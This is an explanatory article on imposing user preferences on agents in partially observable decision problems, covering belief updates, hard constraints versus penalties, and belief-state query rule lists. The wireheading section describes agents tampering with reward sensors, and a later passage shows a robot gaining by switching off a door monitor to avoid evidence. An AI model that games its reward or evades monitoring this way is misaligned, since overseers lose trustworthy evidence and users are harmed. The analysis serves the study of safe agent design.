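# User Preferences in Partially Observable Decision-Making: Hard Constraints and Objective Terms

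## Acting on a belief, and two ways to impose a preference

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes decisions step by step in a world whose state it cannot fully see. Researchers have studied planning in such worlds since the 1960s, first in operations research and later in artificial intelligence. They have applied the model to robot navigation, medical treatment and other settings where sensors err and relevant facts are often hidden. The usual question is how the agent can best reach its goal, but users also care about how it gets there, such as whether a robot that arrives on time drove through a room where someone was asleep.

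A user preference is a requirement or wish about the agent's behaviour, distinct from the goal. An engineer can impose one by allowing only behaviour that complies with it, or by adding a penalty for non-compliance to the quantity the agent optimises. Both methods also apply to agents that observe the state fully, but partial observability makes them harder to use because the preference usually concerns the hidden state, such as whether anyone is in the room, and the agent has only a probability estimate of that state.

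### The model and the belief

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gave a formulation of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) that later work still uses. A POMDP has finite sets of states, actions and observations. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. An observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability that the agent then observes o. A reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. Without the observations and the observation function, a POMDP is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the state at every step and needs no other information about the past.

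In a POMDP, a single observation seldom identifies the state. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot in an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. A single best guess would lose most of this information, so the robot keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution b over the states. b(s) is the probability of state s given everything the robot has done and observed. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the robot has it, further detail about past actions and observations would neither add information about the current state nor help the robot earn more reward.

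After each action a and observation o, the agent computes a new belief by Bayes' rule, in two steps. It first predicts where the action has taken the world:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

It then corrects the prediction in the light of the observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · b̄(s′) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator is the overall probability of observing o, which is the sum of the numerator over all s′. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

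A four-cell corridor from the 1998 paper illustrates the two steps. The third cell is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three cells look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; at a wall the agent stays put. Suppose the agent starts with probability one third on each ordinary cell, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief over the four cells becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the probability of the last cell rises to 0.736.

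The update is easy to get wrong. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) acknowledge in *Belief-State Engine* that the algorithm in an earlier version of their work left out the prediction step, an omission that gives a false belief whenever actions change the state. They study language-model agents, which typically act on a growing text log and keep no explicit belief. They put the Bayesian update into a separate module and showed the language model only the resulting probabilities. This improved the agents' returns and made their decisions more consistent on two simulated tasks, but the module used a model of each environment, which may not be available in real deployments.

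### Policies, returns and goals

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every belief or history. Its expected return is the average total reward it earns, either over a fixed number of steps (the horizon) or over an endless run in which a discount factor below one shrinks later rewards. Because the belief summarises the past, planners can treat the problem as a fully observed MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for taking action a at belief b is then the average Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks odd, because the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing it is in a good state. They answer that an agent with a correct model has correct probabilities, so the average is the true expected reward, but this argument depends entirely on the model being correct.

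Randomising does not help such an agent. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, give the short argument for a finite horizon: a randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so its expected return is an average of theirs and cannot exceed the best of them. (A separate limit on expected violations can change this.)

For many tasks the natural aim is to reach some state soon, and the goal-oriented POMDP fits that aim better than a table of rewards. In the version that Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee (2018), in *Goal-HSVI*, use, every action outside the goal has a positive cost, nothing is discounted, and the run incurs no further cost once the agent arrives. The agent always knows when it has arrived, and it can never enter a dead end from which the goal is out of reach. The lowest achievable expected cost V from a belief b satisfies the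 Bellman equation

V(b) = minₐ { Σₛ b(s) · c(s, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) · V(b′) }

where c(s, a) is the cost of the action and b′ is the updated belief after a and o. In words: pay for the next action, then continue as well as possible from whatever belief the next observation produces. Bonet and Geffner (2009) showed how to transform discounted POMDPs into this form, so it is less special than it looks.

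Bramblett and Srivastava (2024), in *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs*, simplify further and assign a cost of one to each step before the goal. Expected cost is then the expected time to the goal, so nobody has to invent reward values. Their formula multiplies each possible arrival time, up to a fixed horizon, by its probability and adds the results. Runs that have not reached the goal by the horizon add nothing to the sum, so it measures speed fairly only when nearly every run arrives in time.

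Dynamic programming finds the best policy in polynomial time when the state is fully observed, but finding it exactly under partial observation is hard. For a finite horizon, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any such problem. For an infinite horizon with discounting, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, report that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given return. This matters less in practice because, as *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) points out, discounting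 makes distant rewards negligible, so the approximate version reduces to a finite horizon.

Dobson and colleagues trace the difficulty to two sources. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and a grid fine enough to cover the space of beliefs grows exponentially with the number of states. They also found that both problems ease when a single observation identifies each state correctly with at least some fixed probability. A near-optimal policy then takes quasipolynomial time to find, which is longer than polynomial but far shorter than exponential. Restricting an agent to compliant policies does not necessarily make the search easy, because finding the best policy is NP-hard even among those that react only to the current observation.

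### The goal and the preference as separate things

Researchers have often written the goal and the aversion into the same reward. The standard example is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues used to illustrate their methods. An agent faces two closed doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other door gives 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. With one decision left and no idea where the tiger is, the agent listens, because opening a door has an expected value of −45. It opens a door only if the probability of a tiger behind it is at most 0.10. Over a long run, its best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

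The cut-off of 0.10 follows from the penalty of 100 and is not stated in the problem's description. With a penalty of 20, the same one-step calculation would have the agent open a door with a 36% chance of a tiger behind it. Letting the penalty set the cut-off may be acceptable for a tiger, since the penalty stands for injury to the agent and somebody can perhaps put a number on that. When a user simply does not want something to happen, the number chosen to represent that preference may represent it poorly.

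Bramblett and Srivastava distinguish the user's goal from the user's preference. In their running example, a robot on a spaceship has lost communication with the ship, and either the robot or the ship may be broken. The goal is to repair whichever is actually broken. Every repair risks new failures, and the user would rather take that risk with the robot than with the ship. The robot should therefore try to repair itself if it is probably broken, and otherwise try to repair the ship if the ship is probably broken. The goal refers to the true state, while the preference refers to what the robot has reason to believe about that state. The goal does not imply the preference, so a policy could reach the goal quickly while ignoring the preference.

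They give two arguments against expressing such preferences through rewards. First, reward design takes much trial and error, and even experts working on simple, fully observable tasks produce rewards that lead to unintended behaviour. Second, under partial observability, if a designer attaches reward directly to the belief, the agent can collect reward by steering its own belief, a failure known as wireheading. This second argument applies to rewards for being confident or for seeming to comply, but not to the averaged reward of Kaelbling and colleagues, because the designer still defines that reward on states.

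### Two optimisation problems

Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π on the goal alone, Π for the set of all policies and N(π) for the expected number of times that π violates the preference in a run. The first approach treats the preference as a hard constraint. It picks out a set C of compliant policies within Π and then solves

maximise J(π) over all π in C.

The second treats the preference as an objective term. It leaves every policy available, fixes a penalty weight w, and solves

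maximise J(π) − w · N(π) over all π in Π.

In a goal-oriented problem, where J(π) is minus the expected time, the second problem is to minimise expected time plus w times the expected number of violations. The designer has to choose the weight w, which is measured in minutes per violation.

The hard constraint needs no such exchange rate, but the designer must define the set C. This means deciding whether compliance concerns hidden states or beliefs, and whether it must hold on every run or only on average. If C is empty, the first problem has no solution and the designer learns that the preference is unattainable as stated, whereas the second problem still returns a policy.

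The two also affect planning differently. If a violation depends only on the state and the action, the designer can subtract w from the reward wherever a violation occurs and use any existing solver on the resulting ordinary POMDP. A constraint on whole policies generally requires specialized methods. However, exact planning is so hard that planners usually stop at an imperfect policy. A planner that considers only members of C still returns a compliant policy when it stops early. Under a penalty, a poor search can produce a slow policy, or one with more violations than the optimal policy would have.

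A third formulation, between these two, caps the expected violations. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, maximise reward subject to a limit on a separate expected cost. Their algorithm uses an expression that closely resembles the penalised objective: reward minus a multiplier times the cost in excess of the limit. It adjusts the multiplier as it learns, to meet the limit, whereas the designer fixes w in the penalised objective above.

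### The delivery example

An invented example illustrates the choice. A robot has to deliver a parcel at the other end of a house. The route through a bedroom takes 2 minutes, and the detour takes 8. The bedroom is occupied with probability 0.3. An occupant would not slow the robot down, but the user does not want it to enter while someone is inside. Before choosing a route, the robot may listen at the door once, for 1 minute. It hears correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the bedroom is occupied. Each minute before delivery adds a penalty of one unit.

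The hidden part of the state is whether the bedroom is occupied. Listening does not change this, so the prediction step leaves the probability of occupancy at 0.3 and only the correction step changes it. The robot hears "quiet" either when the room is empty and it hears correctly (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56) or when the room is occupied and it hears wrongly (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). The probability of "quiet" is therefore 0.62, and hearing it lowers the probability of occupancy to 0.06 / 0.62, or 0.097. The probability of "noise" is 0.38, made up of 0.24 from occupied rooms and 0.14 from empty ones, and hearing it raises the probability of occupancy to 0.24 / 0.38, or 0.632.

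Three policies are worth considering.

| Policy | Expected time | Runs that enter an occupied bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | 2 minutes | 30% |
| Listen, enter if quiet, otherwise detour | 5.28 minutes | 6% |
| Detour | 8 minutes | 0% |

The middle row follows from the update. With probability 0.62 the robot hears "quiet" and delivers after a total of 3 minutes, and with probability 0.38 it hears "noise" and takes 9 minutes, so the average is 5.28 minutes. The robot violates the preference only in the 6% of runs where the room is occupied but it hears "quiet".

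Three other deterministic policies exist, and each is worse than one in the table. Listening and then entering regardless of the sound takes 3 minutes and violates the preference in 30% of runs. Listening and then always taking the detour takes 9 minutes, one more than the detour alone. Entering only after "noise" takes 6.72 minutes on average and violates the preference in 24% of runs, so it is slower and violates the preference more often than the opposite policy.

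If only the goal mattered, listening would waste time, because the bedroom route takes 2 minutes whoever is inside. The robot listens only because of the user's preference, whereas the agent in the tiger problem listens to improve its own reward. Listening and acting on the result adds 3.28 minutes to the average delivery and prevents four in five violations. Preventing the remaining fifth takes another 2.72 minutes.

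## What it means to comply, and what a guarantee says

The robot that listens at the bedroom door and enters only if it hears "quiet" still disturbs someone in 6% of runs. Whether it complies with the user's preference depends on what the user asked for. The request may concern the hidden state (whether anyone is inside) or the robot's belief about it. It may apply to every run, to most runs or to an average. Any guarantee of compliance also depends on facts about the world, sometimes only a correct floor plan and sometimes the exact error rate of the robot's hearing.

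### Hidden states and beliefs

Suppose the user tells the robot to "enter only if occupancy is below 10% likely". The robot can hold three beliefs, and only the one after "quiet", a 0.097 probability of occupancy, allows it to enter. It obeys the instruction in every run, including the 6 in 100 in which it meets an occupant. If the instruction were "never enter while someone is inside", the same behavior would violate it in those 6 runs.

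Compliance on beliefs has a practical advantage because the robot can check it before acting, and an auditor can check it afterwards from the record of actions and observations. Checking compliance on the hidden state would require seeing that state directly.

A belief-level rule still has consequences for hidden states. If the robot enters only when the probability of occupancy is at most δ, and its probabilities are correct, then

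expected entries into an occupied room ≤ δ × expected entries.

In the example, the robot meets an occupant on 9.7% of entries, just within the limit. The limit bounds a frequency, so the chance of at least one disturbance still grows with use. A robot that makes one delivery a day for thirty days, with independent conditions each day, has an 84% chance of disturbing someone at least once (1 − 0.94³⁰). A user who agreed to "below 10% likely" may not have expected that.

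Some requirements concern beliefs themselves. *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020) discusses the law as an example. Negligence is failing to take the care a prudent person would take, while recklessness is knowingly exposing others to a risk. Recklessness usually carries the heavier penalty, even if the harm is identical. Because the difference depends on what the person knew, people have a reason to know less.

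### Every run, most runs and the average

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a strict standard. The designer names a set of states to avoid and a set to reach. A policy is "winning" if it enters the first set with probability zero and eventually reaches the second with probability one. One weaker standard allows a violation in a small share of runs, and another limits the expected number of violations.

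For a single delivery, the probability of a violation equals the expected number of violations, because the robot can violate the preference only once. The two can differ when a run offers several opportunities. An expected 0.06 violations per run could mean that six runs in a hundred contain one violation each or that one run in a hundred contains six, and the person trying to sleep might well care which.

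A limit on an average can also allow violations that the agent expects. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover whose expected wheel damage, calculated at the start, must be at most 5. The rover prefers a tunnel that is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks cause damage of 10. A second tunnel is certainly clear. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so when it reports rocks, the expected damage in the preferred tunnel rises to 8. The optimal policy still takes that tunnel, because the expected damage is only 2 when the sensor reports no rocks, which keeps the average at 5. The rover therefore knowingly exceeds the limit in half of all runs. Forbidding violations in every run would prevent this, but Ho and colleagues warn that such a worst-case rule may be too conservative when the state is uncertain.

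### When certain compliance is impossible

In the delivery example, the detour lets the robot comply with certainty. Suppose building work closes the detour, so the robot can deliver only by going through the bedroom. Listening helps, but after one "quiet" there is still a 9.7% chance that the bedroom is occupied. If the robot could listen repeatedly, with independent errors, each "quiet" would divide the odds of occupancy by four. The probability would fall to 2.6% after two and to about 0.04% after five, but never to zero. The only policy certain to disturb nobody is to stay outside, which means never delivering the parcel.

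Carr and colleagues explain that whether a winning policy exists depends only on the belief support, the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. A one-in-a-million chance of an occupant therefore rules out certain compliance just as a 30% chance does. Certain compliance is impossible when every policy that reaches the goal could end in a violation. Further observation changes this only if it can exclude a state outright, as a camera would if it never showed an empty room while someone was inside.

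The robot can still obey the 10% rule with the detour closed. It listens once, then delivers in 62% of runs and gives up in the other 38%. This prevents four in five of the violations that entering at once would cause, which may be all the user wanted. But if even one violation is unacceptable, the user needs to know that there is no acceptable way to deliver, and a planner using the 10% rule will not report that. The two kinds of compliance coincide only at a threshold of zero, because a robot that enters only when its belief rules out an occupant never disturbs one, provided the belief's support is correct.

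Guaranteed compliance is thus hard to achieve, but where it is achievable, it requires surprisingly few assumptions. Carr and colleagues block unsafe actions with a filter called a shield. Computing the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the aim is only to avoid bad states, the model can include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes every transition that can. Guaranteeing that the agent also reaches the goal requires a model with exactly the right transitions and an agent that keeps trying every permitted action. This guarantee sets no upper limit on how long the task will take.

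The 6% figure is correct only if the prior of 0.3 and the hearing accuracy of 80% are both right. Compliance with the 10% rule hardly depends on the world if "likely" means likely according to the robot's own calculation. A robot that hears poorly, and whose model overstates its accuracy, would comply with the rule just as consistently but enter occupied rooms more often.

### Rewards on beliefs, and wireheading

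For their objection that rewards on beliefs invite wireheading, Bramblett and Srivastava cite *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016). The running example there is a chess program that earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and is capable enough to alter the sensor that reports its reward. The argument has four premises:

1. The reward depends on evidence that reaches the agent, such as a sensor reading, and not directly on the state of the world.
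2. Some available action changes the evidence without achieving what the designer wanted.
3. The agent predicts this correctly.
4. The agent chooses whatever promises the most reward, and tampering promises more than doing the task.

The agent therefore tampers with its sensors. An agent that maximises a function of the predicted state of the board has no reason to do this, since altering a sensor does not win the game.

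Extending the argument from sensors to beliefs requires the further premise that the agent can push its own belief in a direction it chooses. Everitt and Hutter give an example, though it involves a belief about the designer's wishes rather than the state of the world. Their chess program gives probability 2/3 to the (true) hypothesis that a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that a loss is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both hypotheses. Losing is therefore worth −1/3 on average, and the program should avoid it. But the program can also lose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the false hypothesis fits a loss followed by that reading, so the program would then assign it probability 1 and value the loss at 1, which leads it to lose on purpose.

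This works because the program updates on a reading it has forged as if the reading were genuine. A correct Bayesian update would not allow this. Pozzi and colleagues show that the probability-weighted average of the beliefs an agent may hold after an observation equals its belief beforehand. If a robot covers its own microphone and its model accounts for the covering, it learns nothing from the silence that follows. The further premise holds only if the model leaves out the tampering, for instance because the update still applies the microphone's normal error rates.

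*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents belief-based rewards as a solution to input tampering. In its example, an agent meant to gather diamonds can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. If the reward is computed from the latest image, the agent is rewarded for the pictures. Computing the reward from the agent's belief can avoid this, because the belief also depends on what the agent saw and did earlier. For this to work, the agent must have no incentive to alter its predictive model, the reward function must interpret the belief correctly, and observations must sometimes reveal progress on the task.

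So the wireheading objection is weaker than it first looks against an agent that updates correctly, but such an agent can still exploit a belief reward by choosing what to find out. Correct updating fixes the average of its later beliefs but not their spread. The spread makes no difference if the reward is proportional to the probability that the room is empty. But if the agent earns a bonus for being at least 90% sure that the room is empty, it gains from looking while it is below 90% and from not looking once it is above.

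Everitt and Hutter propose a hard constraint on beliefs as the remedy. The agent may take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe afterward match the rewards implied by its beliefs about what the designer wants. Under this constraint, the chess program again values a loss at −1/3 and tries not to lose. The proof covers only a single action and a single reward, so it doesn't settle whether the result holds for longer sequences.

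### Hard rules, and the motive not to look

Bramblett and Srivastava write that their approach, which constrains beliefs instead of rewarding them, avoids wireheading. They are right about the reward, since the agent earns nothing for holding a belief. But the constraint makes the agent's options depend on its belief, which is enough to give it an incentive to hold some beliefs rather than others.

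Under the rule "do not enter if occupancy is at least 50% likely", the robot, whose prior for occupancy is 30%, may enter at once and deliver in 2 minutes. If it listens first and hears "noise", its belief rises above 50% and it must take the detour. Listening would therefore bring its average time to 5.28 minutes, or 4.28 if listening were free. So the robot does not listen, and it obeys the rule in every run while entering an occupied bedroom in 30% of them. If a monitor by the door were about to announce "quiet" or "noise" for free, the robot would deliver sooner on average by taking a minute to switch it off, for a total of 3 minutes. This would be true even of a perfect monitor, with which the average time is 3.8 minutes.

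Pozzi and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model of infrastructure management. A manager who must repair a structure whenever its probability of failure is too high may refuse a free inspection, or even pay to avoid one. They also cite a clean-up project whose managers took few field samples, to reduce the risk of contradicting a computer model that predicted success. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) extends the analysis to sequential decisions. Operations researchers have known of the effect at least since 1974, when Blau published an example in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*. In Blau's example, a constraint had to hold with a given probability. Information had a negative value, and perfect information was worth less than a sample.

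This appears to contradict I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, as summarised in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024). *Don't Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow) argues that the theorem may be false in some cases, but the problem here does not depend on those cases. The usual reason given for the theorem is that an agent can always act as though it had learned nothing, so learning cannot make it worse off on average. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that, for agents that use a range of probabilities, information can do harm when this fallback is unavailable. The 50% rule removes the fallback because it forbids a robot that has heard "noise" from acting as though it had not.

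Without the rule, the lowest expected cost at a given belief is the minimum of several straight lines, one for each action. Such a function is concave, so its average over the possible later beliefs is never more than its value at the present belief. Under the rule, the remaining travel time jumps from 2 minutes to 8 when the probability of occupancy reaches 0.5. The function is then no longer concave, so free information is no longer guaranteed to do no harm.

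The same jump can make a nearly useless signal valuable. Suppose the robot may enter a room only if the probability that it is occupied is below 30%, and its prior is exactly 30%. Without more information, it must take the 8-minute detour. A free sensor that is right just 51% of the time reports "quiet" in about half of runs, which lowers the probability to 29.2% and allows the robot to enter. The average time falls to 4.98 minutes, but the robot now enters an occupied room in 14.7% of runs, up from none.

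A penalty on actual occupancy creates neither distortion. With a penalty of 15 minutes per violation, entering at once gives an expected total of 2 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.5 minutes. Listening first and entering only after "quiet" gives 5.18 minutes if listening takes no time, or 6.18 with the usual minute for listening. If the penalty were much smaller, listening might not be worth a minute, but the robot would never accept a higher expected total to avoid the information. *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* gives a reason not to simply replace the rule with a penalty. In problems like Blau's, it argues, rewriting the constraint as a utility makes information behave normally, but the new problem is not equivalent to the old one.

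A defender of belief rules can reply that the rule may also prescribe when to gather information. The lists of rules in Bramblett and Srivastava assign exactly one action to every belief, and the first rule in one list, for a robot crossing a city, requires a scan whenever the robot is significantly unsure of its location. For the delivery robot, the user could write "enter below 10%, listen from 10% to 50%, otherwise take the detour". At 30% the robot must then listen and cannot choose to remain ignorant.

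This reply works if the user sets the thresholds. In Bramblett and Srivastava's framework, however, the planner chooses them to reach the goal quickly. A planner free to decide what counts as "unlikely to be occupied" could set that threshold above 30% and send the robot straight in. In their spaceship example, where only 12 steps are available, the best policy picks a repair station and heads there whatever the sensors report. It does so because time is short, not because there is an advantage in avoiding information, but a user who wants the robot to look first still has to set, or at least bound, the threshold for looking.

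### A template for guarantees

A complete statement of a guarantee has this form:

*Under this policy, [what is guaranteed, on hidden states or on beliefs] holds [in every run, with a stated probability, or on average, and per what unit], provided that [assumptions about the world, the model and the agent's calculations].*

The delivery policies fill it in as follows.

| Policy | What is guaranteed | How often | Assumptions |
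|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | No entry into an occupied bedroom (hidden state) | Every run | The detour does not pass through the bedroom |
| Listen, enter if quiet | No entry at a calculated occupancy of 10% or more (belief) | Every run | The robot calculates and follows the rule correctly |
| Listen, enter if quiet | No entry into an occupied bedroom (hidden state) | 94% of deliveries | As above, and the 30% prior and 80% hearing accuracy are correct |
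| Enter at once | No entry at a calculated occupancy of 50% or more (belief) | Every run | The robot starts from the 30% prior and receives no further information |

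## Rules over beliefs that determine the agent's actions

A user who tells the delivery robot to enter only if occupancy is below 10% likely restricts one action and leaves the rest of the robot's behaviour open. Bramblett and Srivastava ask the user for a list of rules that assigns an action to every belief, but they let the user write "likely" or "unlikely" in place of numbers. A planner then chooses the numbers that get the agent to its goal soonest. The planner considers only policies that follow the list, so the agent complies with it in every run, whatever numbers the planner chooses.

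### Queries and rule lists

The lists consist of belief-state queries (BSQs). A BSQ tests whether the belief gives some statement a probability above or below a threshold:

b(φ) ∘ Θ

Here φ is a statement about the state, b(φ) is the total probability of the states in which φ is true, ∘ is a comparison such as > or ≤, and Θ is the threshold. Another kind of query concerns facts the agent can observe. For example, a query about the agent's distance from an object has a distance as its threshold. A compound query joins several queries, either all with "and" or all with "or".

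A rule pairs a compound query with an action. Exactly one rule must apply to any belief, and an if-then-else list ensures this, because each rule applies only when those above it have failed and a final "otherwise" covers whatever remains. For the spaceship whose robot has lost communication, the list is:

1. If b(robot broken) > Θ₁, try to repair the robot.
2. Otherwise, if b(ship broken) > Θ₂, try to repair the ship.
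3. Otherwise, wait.

The order expresses the user's preference for risking a repair on the robot before one on the ship. In the model, trying to repair a component means moving towards its repair station, and the goal is to reach the station of a component that is actually broken. Replacing Θ₁ and Θ₂ with numbers turns the list into an ordinary policy. The planner looks for the numbers that minimize expected time while leaving a nonzero chance of reaching the goal before the horizon.

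The delivery robot's list could have a single threshold, T:

1. If b(occupied) < T, enter.
2. Otherwise, if you have not listened yet, listen.
3. Otherwise, take the detour.

The second rule refers to the past, but these policies have no memory beyond the belief, so the designer has to add a state variable that records whether the robot has listened. Bramblett and Srivastava do the same in one of their test problems, where a robot must visit a bank before a store and the state records whether it has been to the bank.

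### Why infinitely many thresholds give finitely many policies

T can take any value from 0 to 1, but the delivery robot can hold only three beliefs about occupancy: 0.3 at the start, 0.097 after "quiet" and 0.632 after "noise". Changing T can affect the robot's actions only if T crosses one of these values. Bramblett and Srivastava prove a corresponding result for any rule list and any finite horizon.

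Their proof uses a strategy tree that starts at the initial belief and has one branch for each rule the agent might apply. Each resulting action has one branch for each possible observation, and each observation leads to an updated belief, where the tree branches on the rules again. The tree stops at the horizon, and each leaf is one complete sequence of rules and observations. The number of leaves is finite because the numbers of rules, observations and steps are all finite.

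When the belief is known, a query becomes an inequality on the threshold T. For example, at the initial belief of 0.3, the condition "b(occupied) < T" means that T is above 0.3. Combining the inequalities along the path to a leaf gives the thresholds under which the agent can reach it. The delivery tree has five leaves.

| Run | Thresholds that permit it | Probability if permitted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
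| Enter at once | T > 0.3 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| Listen, hear "quiet", enter | 0.097 < T ≤ 0.3 | 0.62 | 3 minutes |
| Listen, hear "quiet", detour | T ≤ 0.097 | 0.62 | 9 minutes |
| Listen, hear "noise", detour | T ≤ 0.3 | 0.38 | 9 minutes |
| Listen, hear "noise", enter | None | – | – |

No threshold permits the last run. The robot listens only if a 30% probability is too high for it to enter, so it cannot then enter at 63%. Excluding contradictory runs like this removes a third of the leaves from the spaceship tree at a horizon of two steps, and a larger share at longer horizons.

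Bramblett and Srivastava use the term "braid" for the set of leaves that an agent can reach under one setting of the thresholds. The thresholds fix which rule applies at each belief, so the runs in a braid differ only because the observations differ. The delivery example has three braids: the run in which the robot enters at once, the pair of runs in which it enters only after "quiet", and the pair in which it listens and then always takes the detour.

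No braid is a proper subset of another, because a policy can lose a leaf only by applying a different rule at some belief on the way to that leaf, and the new rule leads to leaves that the old braid lacked. Each setting of the thresholds therefore belongs to exactly one braid, and the braids divide the space of thresholds into finitely many non-overlapping pieces. Two settings in the same piece produce the same action at every belief the agent can reach, so they have the same expected cost. For the delivery robot, expected time is 2 minutes when T is above 0.3, 5.28 minutes when T is between 0.097 and 0.3, and 9 minutes when T is below 0.097.

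The paper describes the pieces as convex, which is true when each rule tests one threshold. A rule that joins two thresholds with "and" can leave an L-shaped piece for the next rule, though the cost is still constant on that piece.

The overall cost is a step function, so it is not convex. The delivery takes 5.28 minutes at T = 0.2 and 2 minutes at T = 0.32. If the cost were convex, the delivery would take at most 3.64 minutes at the midpoint, T = 0.26, but it still takes 5.28. Standard optimisers have trouble with this function because its slope is zero almost everywhere, which gives them no direction to move in, and because there can be several separate low regions when there are two or more thresholds.

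In the spaceship problem the pieces have an exact formula. Each component starts with a 50% chance of being broken, and the robot's belief about a component depends only on d, the number of "broken" readings minus the number of "working" readings:

b(broken) = pᵈ / (pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ)

where p is the accuracy of the sensor. At an accuracy of 60%, the probability is 0.5 with the readings level, and 0.6, 0.692, 0.771 and 0.835 as "broken" goes one, two, three and four readings ahead. Thresholds of 70% and 75% are thus the same instruction, which is to start the repair once "broken" is three readings ahead. A user torn between the two numbers can stop worrying about it.

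### Partition Refinement Search

The number of braids grows exponentially with the horizon, so for most problems nobody can list them all. Partition Refinement Search, the algorithm Bramblett and Srivastava propose, finds the pieces by simulating runs:

1. Start with one piece, the whole space of thresholds, and an infinite estimated cost.
2. Choose a piece to refine.
3. Draw a setting of the thresholds uniformly at random from that piece.
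4. Simulate one run with those thresholds and note which leaf it reaches and what it costs.
5. Work out the full set of thresholds under which that leaf is possible.
6. Split the piece in two. The part where the leaf is impossible keeps the old estimate, and the part where it is possible gets a new estimate that includes this run.
7. Record the piece with the lowest estimate, and return to step 2 until time runs out.

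Suppose the search draws T = 0.5 for the delivery robot. The robot enters at once and takes 2 minutes. This run is possible for any T above 0.3, so the search splits the range at 0.3. It then draws T = 0.2 from the lower part, and the simulated robot hears "noise" and takes 9 minutes. That run is possible throughout the lower part, so the search does not split it. A third draw, T = 0.15, happens to produce "quiet" and a 3-minute delivery, which is possible only above 0.097. The search splits again at 0.097 and estimates the delivery time for thresholds between 0.097 and 0.3 at 6 minutes, the average of 9 and 3. Further runs bring this estimate towards 5.28 minutes. Each run gives information about a range of thresholds, whereas a run of a general-purpose optimiser gives information only about the point it tried.

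By the convergence theorem, the probability of returning the best piece tends to one as the number of samples grows without limit. The search has a positive probability of sampling every leaf that some setting permits, so it eventually finds them all, and its pieces are then exactly the braids. Averaging over many runs then makes the cost estimates accurate. The proof assumes that step 2 gives every piece some chance of selection, but that chance must also not shrink too fast, and the exploration rate does fall over time in the experiments. The theorem gives no bound on how long the search takes.

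Bramblett and Srivastava tried five ways of choosing the piece in step 2. One usually takes the piece with the lowest estimated cost and sometimes a random one. Another, which they use to represent the five in most comparisons, draws pieces at random with weights that depend on estimated cost. Four of the five found policies of similar quality on most problems, although one of these was much slower than the others. The fifth, which favours pieces whose costs vary most, did about as badly as random thresholds on the hardest navigation task. Srivastava, Cheng, Russell and Pfeffer had already used belief-state queries in a 2012 technical report, *First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs*, but they drew the thresholds uniformly at random and did not analyse the cost function.

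### Who decides what "unlikely" means

For the delivery robot, the search returns the piece above 0.3, so the robot enters at once, as it would if the user had stated no preference. It complies with the list every time, because the planner's choice makes 30% count as unlikely. The planner could also have chosen 99%, since any value above 0.3 gives the same delivery time.

The list still excludes three of the six deterministic policies open to the robot. No value of T lets the robot enter after "noise", and none lets it take the 8-minute detour without listening first, so the slowest piece takes 9 minutes. The user can be certain that the robot never enters at one probability of occupancy after refusing to enter at a lower one, but someone who asked not to be disturbed probably wanted more than this consistency.

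The same thing happens in the paper's spaceship example. With both repair stations five steps away and a horizon of 12, expected cost has two local minima. In one, the threshold for a "high likelihood" that the robot is broken is at most 0.16. The robot has had four readings before its fifth and last step, and by the formula above, the probability that it is broken would still be 0.165 even if all four were "working". The first rule therefore applies throughout, and the robot walks to its own repair station regardless of the readings. In the other minimum, the first rule applies only when the robot is at least 83% likely to be broken, while a 10% chance that the ship is broken can count as high.

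The experiments use an equally permissive test of compliance. Bramblett and Srivastava count a run of a policy from DESPOT or SARSOP, two general solvers that ignore the rules, as compliant if at least one setting of the thresholds could have produced it.

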